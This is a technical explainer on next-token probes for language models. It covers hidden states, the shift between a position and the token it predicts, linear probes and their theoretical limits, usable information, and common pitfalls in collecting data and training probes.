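# Probing for the next token: what one hidden state reveals about a language model's coming output

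## Background: hidden states, probes and which token a position predicts

A next-token probe is a small classifier that takes one internal vector of a language model and predicts a token the model has not yet produced. Researchers fit such probes to measure how much of the coming text the model's internal state already determines, and how far ahead. They run the model on text, copy out its vectors and fit the classifier to the copies, leaving the model unchanged.

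### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and other short strings. Its developers normally fix the list of possible tokens, called the vocabulary, before training starts. Llama-2-7b, an open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, and its successor Llama-3-8b has 128,000. Token boundaries often ignore meaning. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Llama-2-7b splitting "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". "Hawaii" takes two tokens with a capital letter and four without. So the next token is not always the next word, and a probe that predicts "astern" after "n", "ort", "he" has only completed a word that had already begun.

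*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) uses GPT-J-6B, an older open model with a vocabulary of 50,400 tokens. Its example prompt is "Madison Square Garden is located in", and the continuation is "New York City". If we count each word as one token for simplicity, the prompt has six positions and the continuation has three tokens.

GPT-J first looks up each token in a table, the embedding, which gives a vector of 4,096 numbers per position. The vectors then pass through 28 layers. A layer has two working parts: attention, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set it out, each part adds its result to the vector that is already there:

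$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + \text{attention output} + \text{feed-forward output}$$

The hidden state $h_i^{\ell}$ is the vector the model computes at token position $i$ and layer $\ell$. With six positions and 28 layers, the example prompt has 168 hidden states, plus the six embeddings below the first layer. Two near-synonyms are common. The "residual stream" is the running sum at a position across the layers, so a hidden state is the residual stream at one layer. "Activation" is a broader term for any internal value, and many papers use it for hidden states.

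Attention in these models reads only the current position and earlier ones, so the hidden state at "Garden" contains nothing from "located", while the state at "in" can draw on the whole prompt. This restriction makes probing for later tokens interesting. If a probe predicts "New" from the state at "in", the information can't have come from the "New" at the next position. In a longer prompt it could have come from an earlier "New York", which is a real worry with repetitive text. The restriction also means that adding tokens at the end leaves all the earlier hidden states unchanged, so a researcher can run a finished text through the model once and collect every state.

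### How a hidden state becomes a token

After the last layer the model applies one more matrix, the unembedding, to the hidden state at the final position. In GPT-J this matrix has 4,096 × 50,400 entries, about 206 million. It produces one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

If a vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits of 5 for "New", 3 for "Manhattan" and 2 for "the", the exponentials would be about 148, 20 and 7. Dividing each by their sum would give probabilities of about 84, 11 and 4 per cent.

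To choose the next token, greedy decoding always takes the one with the highest score, here "New". The program appends "New" to the prompt and runs the model again to get "York", repeating this for each token, so the prompt determines the whole continuation. Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so about one run in nine would continue with "Manhattan", and the text after that would differ. The hidden state at "in" is the same whichever token is drawn, because it is computed before the draw. No probe on that state could therefore predict the sampled token more than 84 per cent of the time in this toy case, a limit that does not apply to greedy decoding.

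Much of the work on probes uses existing text and a third procedure, teacher forcing, which supplies the text's actual earlier tokens while the model predicts a later one, regardless of what the model would have written. If GPT-J processes "Madison Square Garden is located in New York City", the position of "New" yields a prediction for the token after "New", even if the model had given "Manhattan" a higher probability one step before. Training also uses teacher forcing because it lets the model compute its predictions at all positions in parallel.

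Teacher forcing can also make a test easier without anyone noticing. In one method, Pal and colleagues copy the hidden state at "in" into a different prompt, supply "New" as the next token, and check whether the model outputs "York" two tokens after the copied state. A linear probe has to predict "York" from the same hidden state alone.

### The shift by one

The hidden state at "in" starts as the embedding of "in" and stays at that token's position through every layer, but the model uses it to predict the next token, "New". This often causes confusion. When the model predicts "New", it has no hidden state for that token because it has not processed it yet. Once the model has written "New" and passed it through the layers, it has a hidden state at "New", which it uses to predict "York".

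*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains in a refresher on the architecture that the model can produce the next token only from the state at the last prompt token. "Madison" and "Garden" matter a great deal to the answer, but only through the information attention carries from them to the position of "in".

In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) traced this change of role in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, by finding the vocabulary token nearest to each hidden state. One example came from a Wikipedia article on the Fourier transform, which contains the words "musical chord into the intensities". At the position of "chord", the hidden states decoded to "chord" in the first layers, "chords" at layer 10, then an irrelevant "itself" for several layers, and from layer 18 on "into", the correct next token. Over 1,000 sequences of Wikipedia text,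 the hidden states began to match the next token more often than the current one at around layer 17 of 26. The same transition occurred in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B at other depths.

At the position of "musical" in that passage, by contrast, the late layers decoded to "instrument", and "chord", the article's next word, never appeared. "Instrument" is still a sensible guess after "musical". "The next token" can therefore mean either the token in the text or the token the model would write, and the two often differ.

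The offset $k$ is the distance from the position where the hidden state is read to the token being predicted, so $k = 0$ is the current token and $k = 1$ is the next token.

| Hidden state read at | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "located" | located | in | New | York |
| "in" | in | New | York | City |
| "New" | New | York | City | whatever follows |

"York" appears in all three rows, so a claim that a probe "predicts York" is hard to interpret without knowing which position the hidden state came from. At "New", "York" is the model's ordinary next-token prediction, which the unembedding gives without a probe. The model was not trained to output "York" at "in".

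Choosing between "a" and "an" in English is another case of $k = 2$. The choice depends on the first sound of the following word, so it seems to require some information about a word two tokens away. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) tests this by looking for the word at $t+2$ in the state at position $t$, where the model picks the article for $t+1$.

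### Linear probes

A probe is a small model that researchers train on frozen hidden states to predict something, and that something is the target. The standard form is the linear probe:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

$h$ is the hidden state, $W$ is a matrix with one row of weights per possible answer, and $b$ has one extra number per answer. If the target is the token at $k = 2$ in GPT-J, $W$ has 50,400 rows of 4,096 weights. The row for "York" gives a high score when $h$ resembles the hidden states two tokens before "York" in the training examples. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe assigned to the right answer.

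This $W$ has as many entries as the unembedding and, like it, maps a hidden state to a score for each token in the vocabulary. The model therefore already contains a linear readout for $k = 1$ at the last layer, and training a new probe there reveals little. Probing is more informative at lower layers or for tokens further ahead.

The formula comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which is about image classifiers rather than language models. The paper compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, because they take measurements without affecting what they measure. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into categories, the probes misclassified 94 per cent of held-out images after the first block and 31 per cent after the sixteenth. The paper explains that deeper layers put the information about the picture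 into a form that a linear classifier can use, without adding to it.

The same caution applies to language models. When a linear probe fails, a more flexible probe, such as one with an extra nonlinear layer (an MLP probe), may still be able to extract the information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also notes in its review of probing that a model need not depend on the information a successful probe finds.

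*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) still uses exactly this formula to predict coming tokens in models of up to 70 billion parameters. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) includes a simpler linear probe among its baselines, with a single output score averaged over all the positions of a text.

### From the current word to the coming one

Early language probes mostly predicted properties of the current word. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines probing as predicting "some linguistic property" from a model's representations, and in practice that property was often grammatical. In a typical study, *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained classifiers to assign each word one of 45 parts of speech or one of 1,327 finer syntactic tags. They used representations from LSTMs, recurrent networks that predate the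 transformer.

They also ran an experiment that looks much more like next-token probing. They trained a classifier to identify, from a single hidden state, the word a fixed number of steps away. In "I love NLP", with a shift of −2, it would take the state at "NLP" and predict "I". The targets were about 1,000 words of medium frequency. Untrained networks with random weights beat every trained one, because a network does better on this test if it passes on its input intact, and training teaches it to discard some of that input. Several of their models also read the sentence in both directions, so the word to the right was already part of the input and the classifier could retrieve it without predicting it.

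In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained a transformer to predict the next token from left to right and estimated how much information the hidden states at each layer carried about the current token and the next one. They grouped hidden states from 5 million occurrences of common tokens into 10,000 clusters, rather than using a probe, and measured how much the cluster revealed about each token. In higher layers, information about the current token fell and information about the next one rose. They acknowledge that such estimates are rough for vectors with hundreds of dimensions, but the Gemma result seven years later shows the same pattern.

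Voita and colleagues did not look beyond $k = 1$, the token their model was trained to predict. Pal and colleagues studied the tokens at positions $t+2$ and beyond, which the hidden state is not directly trained to predict.

### Converting the papers' numbering

Nearly every group numbers future tokens differently. Pal and colleagues write $N = 0$ for the immediate next token, so their $N = 1$ is "York", not "New". Their wording also varies within the paper, since in the appendix they call $N = 0$ the "currently decoded token" and $N = 1$ the "1st next token". Feucht and colleagues count from the token being read, so their $i = 1$ is the immediate next token. Predicting the token at $N = 1$ is therefore a different and much harder task than predicting the one at $i = 1$.

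*LightMTP* (2026) probes the last hidden state at every distance from 1 to 20. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) writes the distance as $\tau$, and its probe takes as input the hidden states from all layers and all positions so far, which contain far more information than a single vector.

| Work | Its numbering | Offset k |
|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | N = 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
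| Feucht and colleagues | i = −3 to 1 | same as i |
| Ma and Rui | k | same |
| *LightMTP* | k = 1 to 20 | same |
| *Internal Planning in Language Models* | τ ≥ 1 | same as τ |
| Zhang and Bowman | shift of −2 | −2 |

The same letter can mean different things in different papers. Ma and Rui also use $i$, but for a position counted from a line break, so their $i = 0$ is a place in the text, not a distance. Alain and Bengio use $k$ for a layer's index, while in "top-k accuracy" it is the number of guesses a probe may make. Layer numbering can also differ by one between papers. Pal and colleagues number the embedding 0, whereas Feucht and colleagues number it −1 and call the first layer 0.

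Some papers index a hidden state by the token it predicts. In *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization* (2025), $h_i$ summarises the tokens before position $i$ and predicts token $i$. The vector that predicts "New" would therefore have the index of "New", while other papers give the same vector the index of "in".

A simple test catches most of these mistakes in one's own code. At the embedding, before any layer has run, the hidden state contains the current token and nothing about its neighbours. A probe for $k = 0$ should be almost perfect there, while a probe for $k = 1$ can only guess from the current token. If a supposed next-token probe is nearly always right at the embedding, its labels are off by one.

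## Choosing what the probe should predict, and from where

### Why predict what comes next

The easiest label for a hidden state is the token at its own position, but training does little to make a language model preserve that token. The training loss depends on the probability the model gave to each next token, so a hidden state can lower the loss only by helping to predict the next token, either at its own position or at a later one that attends to it.

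Voita and colleagues showed that the training task strongly shapes the hidden states. Besides their next-token model, they trained two transformers with the same architecture, training data and initial parameters, one to fill in masked tokens and one to translate. In the masked-token model, information about the current token also declined at first, but it returned in the top two layers because that model has to output the token at that same position. The translation model lost much less of this information.

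A next-token model's hidden states contain much information about the text already read, so a direction in a state may represent that text or promote a coming token. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separates these two roles using sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a few active directions, or features, from a large learned set. For each feature, the researchers apply the unembedding to its direction and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens. The input score is the fraction of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are in this list. The output score measures how far the listed tokens rise in the model's predictions when the researchers amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".

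One feature at layer 8 fires when the model has just read "primary". It doesn't make the model write "primary", although variants of the word are at the top of its list. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if continuing from "primary". Its input score was 0.82 and its output score about 0.000005. A feature at layer 22 with "hair" at the top of its list had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced sentences about hair.

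They scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were close to zero. In the last third, this was reversed, and in the layers between, both were low.

A probe for the next token at layer 8 could often predict "school" correctly by giving the "primary" direction a large weight in its row for "school", but it would have learned only that "school" tends to follow "primary". A table of word pairs contains the same information, so the probe needs to be compared with a bigram baseline. *From Input to Output*, a 2026 paper on explaining features automatically, reports the same problem in shallow layers, where the tokens found through the unembedding often restate the input that made the feature fire. The paper therefore scores features by how an intervention changes the model's predictions.

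The list of top tokens can mislead in the middle layers too. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe two features that both fire on the word "green" and have green-related tokens at the top of their lists. Suppressing the first changed the model's answer to "What is the color of grass?" from green to red, while suppressing the second did not change that answer. The second turned out to concern colour codes, because suppressing it changed the answer to "What is the hex value of green?" from 00FF00 to 0000FF (blue).

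They then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out the effective feature in each of ten groups of look-alike features. On a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing scores 0.5, it averaged 0.457 when given the text that activates each feature and 0.446 when also given the top tokens. Adding the tokens barely helped, though these results are preliminary and come from a small sample.

### Grammaticality or probability?

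Many probes target a concept, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and for these probes the model's predictions are a confounder. A scrambled sentence is both ungrammatical and improbable. Because the model is trained to estimate probabilities, a probe that separates grammatical sentences from scrambled ones may be detecting only how likely the text is.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, tested whether the hidden states of six open-weight base models encode grammaticality. They took 50,000 sentences from newspaper text and books and made damaged copies by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling a stretch of five tokens. They trained a linear probe to tell originals from damaged copies using the hidden state at the last token, usually a full stop. They then compared the probe with the model's average log-probability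 per token on collections of sentences that linguists had already labelled acceptable or unacceptable.

On CoLA, a set of about 10,000 sentences labelled acceptable or unacceptable, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B ranked a random acceptable sentence above a random unacceptable one about 81% of the time, against 69% for log-probability. The gap was smaller on BLiMP, where each sentence has a near-identical partner with one error. The probe picked the correct sentence about 84% of the time and log-probability 78%. With OLMo-3-7B, the two methods scored almost the same. Log-probability also varies with a sentence's topic and vocabulary, and these differences mostly cancel within a pair, so some of the probe's advantage on CoLA probably comes from this weakness of log-probability.

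A more informative test used pairs like "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", which are both grammatical but not equally plausible. Log-probability separated these pairs better than the probe did. We would not expect this if the probe measured only likelihood. The two scores also correlated only weakly to moderately, between 0.09 and 0.47 depending on the model and test set.

However, a linear regression that Wang and colleagues trained on the hidden states explained between 51 and 73 per cent of the variance in log-probability, so the grammaticality probe could have relied on likelihood. Adding log-probability to the probe as an extra input brought no consistent improvement. Only the comparisons with log-probability could show that the probe had learned something else, because its accuracy on the original and damaged sentences would have looked just as good if it had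 relied on likelihood.

Random insertions and shuffles are cruder than the mistakes people make, and Claude Opus 4.6 rated about 6 per cent of the damaged sentences as acceptable. Because the probe succeeded on the linguists' sentences, it is less likely to have learned only to spot scrambling.

### The case that cannot fail

Some concepts coincide exactly with a choice between two next tokens. If a prompt ends with a yes-or-no question, a probe for the model's answer at the last layer is certain to have a good solution. Let $h$ be the final hidden state, after the model's last normalisation step, and let $u_a$ be the row of the unembedding for token $a$. The logit of $a$ is $u_a \cdot h + c_a$, where $c_a$ is a bias that many models leave out. Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the sum in the denominator, which leaves

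$$\log \frac{p_a}{p_b} = (u_a - u_b) \cdot h + (c_a - c_b)$$

The log-odds of any two tokens are a linear function of the state, as long as the model doesn't change the logits before the softmax. In the toy example, the logits are 5 for "New" and 3 for "Manhattan", so the log-odds are 2 and "New" is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely as "Manhattan", which matches their probabilities of 84 and 11 per cent.

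A linear probe with $W$ equal to the unembedding and $b$ equal to its biases therefore matches these odds exactly for every pair of tokens, so it is guaranteed to succeed at $k = 1$. Running such a probe is still a useful test of the code, because if it fails, either it was trained on too little data or the code has a bug.

In a 2026 forum post on the geometry of hidden states, Guda stresses that a token wins by outscoring every competitor, which depends on the state's angle to many unembedding rows at once. The state therefore need not point towards the winning token, even though the readout is linear. The winning token's row lay about 84 to 87 degrees from the directions in which the states varied most between prompts. This is less surprising than it may sound, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically meet at about 89 degrees. But researchers who compress hidden states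 to their directions of greatest variance before fitting a probe may discard information needed to predict the token.

### What "All or None" proves

Linear probes often work where this derivation does not apply. The closest candidate for a theorem covering those cases is in *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025). Two models can assign identical next-token probabilities to every text and still have different internal vectors. Marconato and colleagues ask whether a linear property of one such model must also hold in the other.

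Their definition of linear probing uses a text $s$ and a query $q$ that follows it. A model has the property for $q$ if some $W$ and $b$ satisfy, for every text $s$,

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W h(s) + b)_i = p(y_i \mid s, q)$$

with the probabilities on the right rescaled over a chosen set of answers $y_i$. In their example $q$ is "Is the text written in English?" and the answers are "yes" and "no". The probe reads the state at the end of $s$, before the question, and has to output the probability that the model would say yes if asked.

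An empty $q$ gives the trivial case above. If $q$ is the single token "New", the definition describes $k = 2$ under teacher forcing. A fixed matrix applied to the state at "in" would have to give the odds of "York" against "Jersey" after "New". The paper also derives this matrix. If appending $q$ changes the relevant part of the state by a fixed linear map, $h \to A_q h + a_q$, the probe's row for token $i$ is $A_q^\top u_i$, where $u_i$ is the token's unembedding row.

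Marconato and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, either all models with the same next-token distribution have such a property or none do. The main condition is that the property depends only on components of the state that affect next-token probabilities. The other components can be distorted freely without changing the output, so the theorem cannot constrain them.

The theorem does not prove that any model has the property for a given $q$, and Marconato and colleagues leave open why linear properties emerge, "if they do at all". It covers only the final state, not intermediate layers, and it requires the two models' distributions to match exactly, which won't happen in practice with separately trained models. Experiments are still needed to show whether a linear probe can predict "York" from the hidden state at "in".

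### Where a success is informative

The guarantee holds only at the last layer and for $k = 1$, because the unembedding turns the last layer's state into scores for the next token alone. The state at an earlier layer, such as layer 10, still has to pass through attention and nonlinear functions, so it need not hold the next token in linear form. A researcher can also choose to predict a property of the whole answer, such as whether it will be long or correct. But if the next token reveals the property, as "Sorry" reveals a refusal, the probe may only be detecting that token.

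For offsets of 2 or more, the choice of layer also affects what a probe's success could mean. Attention in each layer reads the states of earlier positions from the layer below, so only the unembedding reads the last layer's output. That output can therefore affect later positions only through the token the model writes. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) calculates that this token carries at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000. If a probe finds "York" only in the last-layer state at "in", the model cannot use that copy when it later writes "York". It could use a copy in a middle layer, but finding one there does not show that it does.

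### Four possible targets

"The next token" can mean four things, and papers do not always make clear which one a probe was trained on.

| Target | What it records | Best possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus token | what the text contains next | unknown, depends on how predictable the text is |
| Greedy token | the model's highest-scoring token | 100 per cent accuracy |
| Sampled token | one random draw from the model | the average probability of the top token |
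| Full distribution | the model's probability for every token | an exact match |

The corpus token is the easiest target to obtain, since any text supplies it for every position and offset. But the probe's score then depends on the text as much as on the model. In the Fourier article, the model favoured "instrument" after "musical", and a probe that correctly read "instrument" from the state would be marked wrong because the article has "chord". The model's own accuracy on the text is a useful reference for such a probe, but not a strict limit. A probe trained on legal contracts, for example, could learn their stock phrases and predict other contracts more accurately than a general model.

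Using the greedy token as the target removes this mismatch, but it requires generating a continuation for every prompt if $k$ is 2 or more. It also ignores how close the probabilities were. If the model gives one token 31 per cent and another 30, a probe that chooses the second gets no credit. Greedy text can also fall into loops, where a probe may do well by repeating earlier tokens.

Sampled tokens match how people usually run chatbots, but the draw adds noise that no probe can remove. The 84 per cent limit in the toy example applies in general: whatever token a probe names, it is right with the probability the model gave that token, and the best it can do is to name the top one every time:

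$$\text{expected accuracy} \leq \text{average of } \max_v p_v$$

Suppose a test set has 1,000 positions, and the model's top token has a probability of 0.9 at half of them and 0.3 at the other half. If the target tokens are sampled, a probe that always predicts the top token will get 450 + 150 = 600 right on average, or 60 per cent. Random variation in the sampling will typically change the count by about a dozen. If the targets are greedy tokens, the same predictions will all be right. A probe that reaches 54 per cent on sampled tokens therefore has nine tenths of the maximum expected accuracy, and it makes no sense to compare that 54 per cent with another group's 80 per cent on greedy tokens.

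The ceiling on accuracy usually falls for later tokens, because each sampled token adds uncertainty. Suppose the model writes "New" with probability 0.84 and then "York" 95 per cent of the time. If "York" can't appear second after any other token, its probability at $k = 2$ is about 0.80. In sampled text, some of the drop in accuracy with distance therefore comes from sampling rather than from what the state holds.

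Training on the full distribution avoids the noise because the probe learns to match all of the model's probabilities, including the 11 per cent on "Manhattan". The lowest cross-entropy the probe can reach is the entropy of the model's own distribution, about 0.52 in the toy example. Researchers usually subtract this entropy to get the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match.

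At $k = 1$ the full distribution costs nothing extra, because the model computes it anyway. At $k = 2$ it is a sum over every token $v$ that could come in between:

$$p(x_{t+2} = y) = \sum_v p(x_{t+1} = v)\; p(x_{t+2} = y \mid x_{t+1} = v)$$

For GPT-J, that means 50,400 continuations for a single position. In practice, a researcher would sample some continuations and use the frequencies, or keep only the most likely tokens.

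### How much can a simple probe use?

Greedy decoding has no ceiling of this kind, because the prompt determines the whole continuation. In principle, a single hidden state does too. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that different prompts produce different states at the last token, even after training. With unlimited computing power, one could recover "Madison Square Garden is located in" from the state at "in", then run GPT-J on it to get the next 500 tokens. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) attempts this inversion from the states at all positions and treats the difficulty as one of efficiency.

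Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, is therefore useless for comparing offsets here. Both the state and the prompt contain all the information about the greedy token, whether $k = 1$ or $k = 500$.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues made the same argument about grammatical labels in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). A model computes its vectors from the sentence, so the vectors cannot contain more information about parts of speech than the sentence does. If no two sentences share the same vectors, they contain exactly as much. The paper concludes that researchers who want to estimate mutual information should use the most accurate probe they can build, however complex.

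Choosing the most accurate probe doesn't work for greedy continuations. The most accurate probe possible would recover the prompt from the hidden state and rerun the language model, scoring 100 per cent at every offset and every layer. Pimentel and colleagues recognised the general problem themselves and called for a formal definition of how easily a probe can extract information.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied one the same year. They begin by fixing a set $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty about a target $Y$ given $X$ is the lowest average loss that any permitted predictor can reach:

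$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

Usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is how much this loss falls when the predictor may see $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

For a linear probe, $X$ is the hidden state and $Y$ is the token at offset $k$. Without the state, the best probe sets $W$ to zero and uses $b$ to match the overall token frequencies. If that probe has a loss of 6.5 nats and the best linear probe on the state has a loss of 4.1, the state holds 2.4 nats of linearly usable information about the token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits).

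Xu and colleagues illustrate the idea with encryption. An encrypted message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the decrypted one, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message creates usable information, even though processing can never increase mutual information. A language model's layers can similarly create usable information for a linear probe, as the deeper layers did in Alain and Bengio's image classifier. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the reverse situation, in which a vector contains a lot of information about a target, but in such a nonlinear form that a simple predictor can extract little of it.

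The result depends on the choice of $\mathcal{V}$. An MLP probe that can reproduce any linear probe will extract at least as much information given enough data, but may overfit with too little. Neither family matches what the model can do with its own states. The layers above may extract something that a linear probe misses, and a large MLP may combine details that the model never combines. A usable-information figure should therefore be reported with the probe type, layer, offset and target. If a linear probe at $k = 5$ does no better than token frequencies on greedy text, the state still determines the token completely, but not in a form that a linear probe can read.

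## Collecting hidden states, training the probe and setting baselines

### From text to training examples

A probe is trained on pairs of a hidden state and the token $k$ positions later. The researcher has to generate the text first if the targets are greedy tokens, but not if they are tokens from the corpus. Ma and Rui took 1,200 passages from the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection, had each model continue them greedily, and saved its hidden states as it generated.

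The researcher then stores the hidden states by layer and position. The simplest way to get them is to run the prompt and continuation together through the model once more. This reproduces the states from generation, apart from rounding differences. For GPT-J, 100,000 positions at 28 layers make 2.8 million vectors of 4,096 numbers, or about 23 gigabytes at two bytes per number.

The label for the state at position $t$ is the token at position $t+k$. The last $k$ positions of each document have no label and must be left out. Otherwise, code that joins documents together will label these positions with tokens from the start of the next document.

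The researcher next divides the examples into training, validation and test sets, keeping all of each document in the same set. An article on Madison Square Garden may contain "New York City" a dozen times. If individual positions are assigned to the sets at random, the probe is trained on some of these occurrences and tested on others, so it can score well by memorizing the article. Ma and Rui split their data by passage, using 1,000 passages for training and 200 for validation. Feucht and colleagues used separate samples of the Pile, with 428,000 tokens for training, 279,000 for validation and 273,000 for testing.

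A careful split keeps test passages out of the probe's training data, but GPT-J may have memorised some of them because it was trained on the Pile. The probe could then predict the next words of those passages from GPT-J's hidden states more accurately than it would for a new text.

### Errors that leak the answer

The most damaging mistake is to pair a token with its own hidden state, which happens easily with generated text. In the widely used Hugging Face software, the first generation step returns states for all the prompt positions, and each later step returns the state for one new position. In the Madison Square Garden example, the state used to predict "New" is therefore the last one from the first step, and the state at "New" comes from the second step. Suppose a researcher discards the first step because its shape differs from the others, then pairs the remaining states with the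 generated tokens in order. The state at "New" is now labeled "New", so the probe is trained on $k=0$ and will be almost perfect in the early layers.

A commenter in the forum thread *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs* warns against confusing the hidden state used to predict a token with the final-layer state at that token. In a quick, informal check on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, the commenter found only moderate similarity between the two. We would expect this, because the second state is used to predict the token after it.

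At $k=2$ the same mistake produces $k=1$ labels, which are harder to notice. The embedding test doesn't catch them, because the embedding of "in" contains no information about "New". Testing the probe at the last layer does, because on greedy text a linear readout there can predict the $k=1$ token every time. If a supposed $k=2$ probe is nearly perfect at that layer, its labels are off by one.

Averaging the hidden states over a whole passage leaks the answer to the probe, because the average includes the states at the target token and after it. Saving the generated token IDs is safer than saving the text, because tokenising the text again can split words differently and so shift every later label. Printing twenty pairs of current and target tokens as text and reading them catches most of these errors.

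### More weights than examples

A full linear probe for GPT-J is as large as the model's unembedding, with about 206 million weights. Pal and colleagues trained theirs on 100,000 tokens, or about 2,000 weights per training example. They trained one probe for each combination of 28 layers and four offsets, for a total of 23 billion weights, nearly four times as many as GPT-J itself has. Newer models have larger vocabularies. Gemma-3-27B has a vocabulary of 262,208 tokens and hidden states of 5,376 numbers, so a single probe for it has 1.4 billion weights.

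With 100,000 examples, each GPT-J token is the label about twice on average, but a few common tokens make up much of any text, so thousands of tokens never appear as labels. For these tokens, training can only adjust the rows of $W$ to give low scores.

When there are fewer examples than dimensions, a linear probe can fit any labels. Ma and Rui also trained probes to predict rhyme words from 1,000 couplets, and the hidden states of their three largest models have between 5,120 and 8,192 dimensions. Unless the 1,000 states are linearly dependent, there is a $W$ that reproduces all the labels, even if they are shuffled. Perfect training accuracy would therefore be uninformative, and all the evidence has to come from the 200 held-out couplets.

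Several remedies reduce the number of weights. For GPT-J and 100,000 training tokens, the arithmetic is as follows.

| Probe | Weights | Weights per training token |
|---|---|---|
| Full vocabulary | 206.4 million | 2,064 |
| Predict a final hidden state, reuse the unembedding | 16.8 million | 168 |
| Only 1,000 permitted tokens | 4.1 million | 41 |
| Full vocabulary, rank 64 | 3.5 million | 35 |

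In the second row, the probe estimates the final-layer state at a later position as a vector of 4,096 numbers, which the model's own unembedding turns into logits. To predict "York" from the state at "in", the probe is trained to reproduce the final-layer state at "New". Every example supplies 4,096 numbers to fit instead of one label, and a token that never occurs in the training data can still get the highest score, because the unembedding already has a row for it. However, the probe can only produce combinations of scores that the unembedding allows. Pal and colleagues tried both forms and found them about equally accurate, with the hidden-state version marginally better near the last layer. With that much data, the other form's extra 190 million weights brought no clear benefit.

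Restricting the vocabulary, as Zhang and Bowman did with their 1,000 words, makes the probe small, but its score then covers only those words. Researchers can drop positions with other labels, which changes the test set, or merge them into one class called "other", which creates a large and often easy target. Every baseline has to treat these positions the same way as the probe.

A low-rank probe keeps the whole vocabulary and writes $W$ as a product $AB$, where $B$ reduces the hidden state to $r$ numbers and $A$ maps them to token scores. With $r=64$, $A$ has 3.2 million weights and $B$ has 0.26 million. The probe can use only 64 directions of the hidden state, which may be too few to tell thousands of tokens apart.

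Regularisation penalises large weights without changing the number of weights. Ma and Rui used a weight decay of 0.001 and stopped training after ten passes through the data. Feucht and colleagues tried random combinations of training settings and kept the one that did best on the validation tokens.

### Training, choosing a layer and testing once

Training a probe involves few decisions but can require a lot of computing. Feucht and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of five offsets at the embedding, each of 32 layers and the final output, for a total of 170 probes per model. Each probe took six to eight hours to train on one graphics card, so each model required more than 1,000 hours.

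A badly trained probe can miss information that a hidden state contains. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, which used Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, two small open models with published checkpoints from throughout their training. They fitted linear regressions to predict a token's log-probability from a hidden state. The average target was −6.93, and the probe's bias started near zero. Adam, the training algorithm, moves a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the bias could move only about 1.5 over the whole of training.

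For Pythia-410M, the predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values, but $R^2$, the share of variance explained, was −2.99, far worse than always predicting the average. When Wang and colleagues subtracted the average from the targets before training, $R^2$ rose to 0.83.

The bias of a next-token probe also has to learn how common each token is. Ma and Rui's rhyme probes trained for about 320 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001, so by the same rule their biases could move only about 0.03. $W$ therefore had to learn the frequencies as well. Starting $b$ at the logarithms of the token frequencies would avoid the problem.

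The layer, weight decay and rank should be chosen on the validation data, and the test set should be used once, on the chosen probe. Testing all 28 probes, one per layer, and reporting the best score would overstate accuracy. On 1,000 test tokens, a probe with a true accuracy of 25 per cent will typically score about 1.4 points too high or too low. The best of 28 such scores would be about 2.7 points too high on average if the scores were independent. Probes at neighbouring layers make many of the same errors, so the real inflation is smaller. Ma and Rui describe only a training and a validation set, so the scores at their best layers are probably somewhat inflated.

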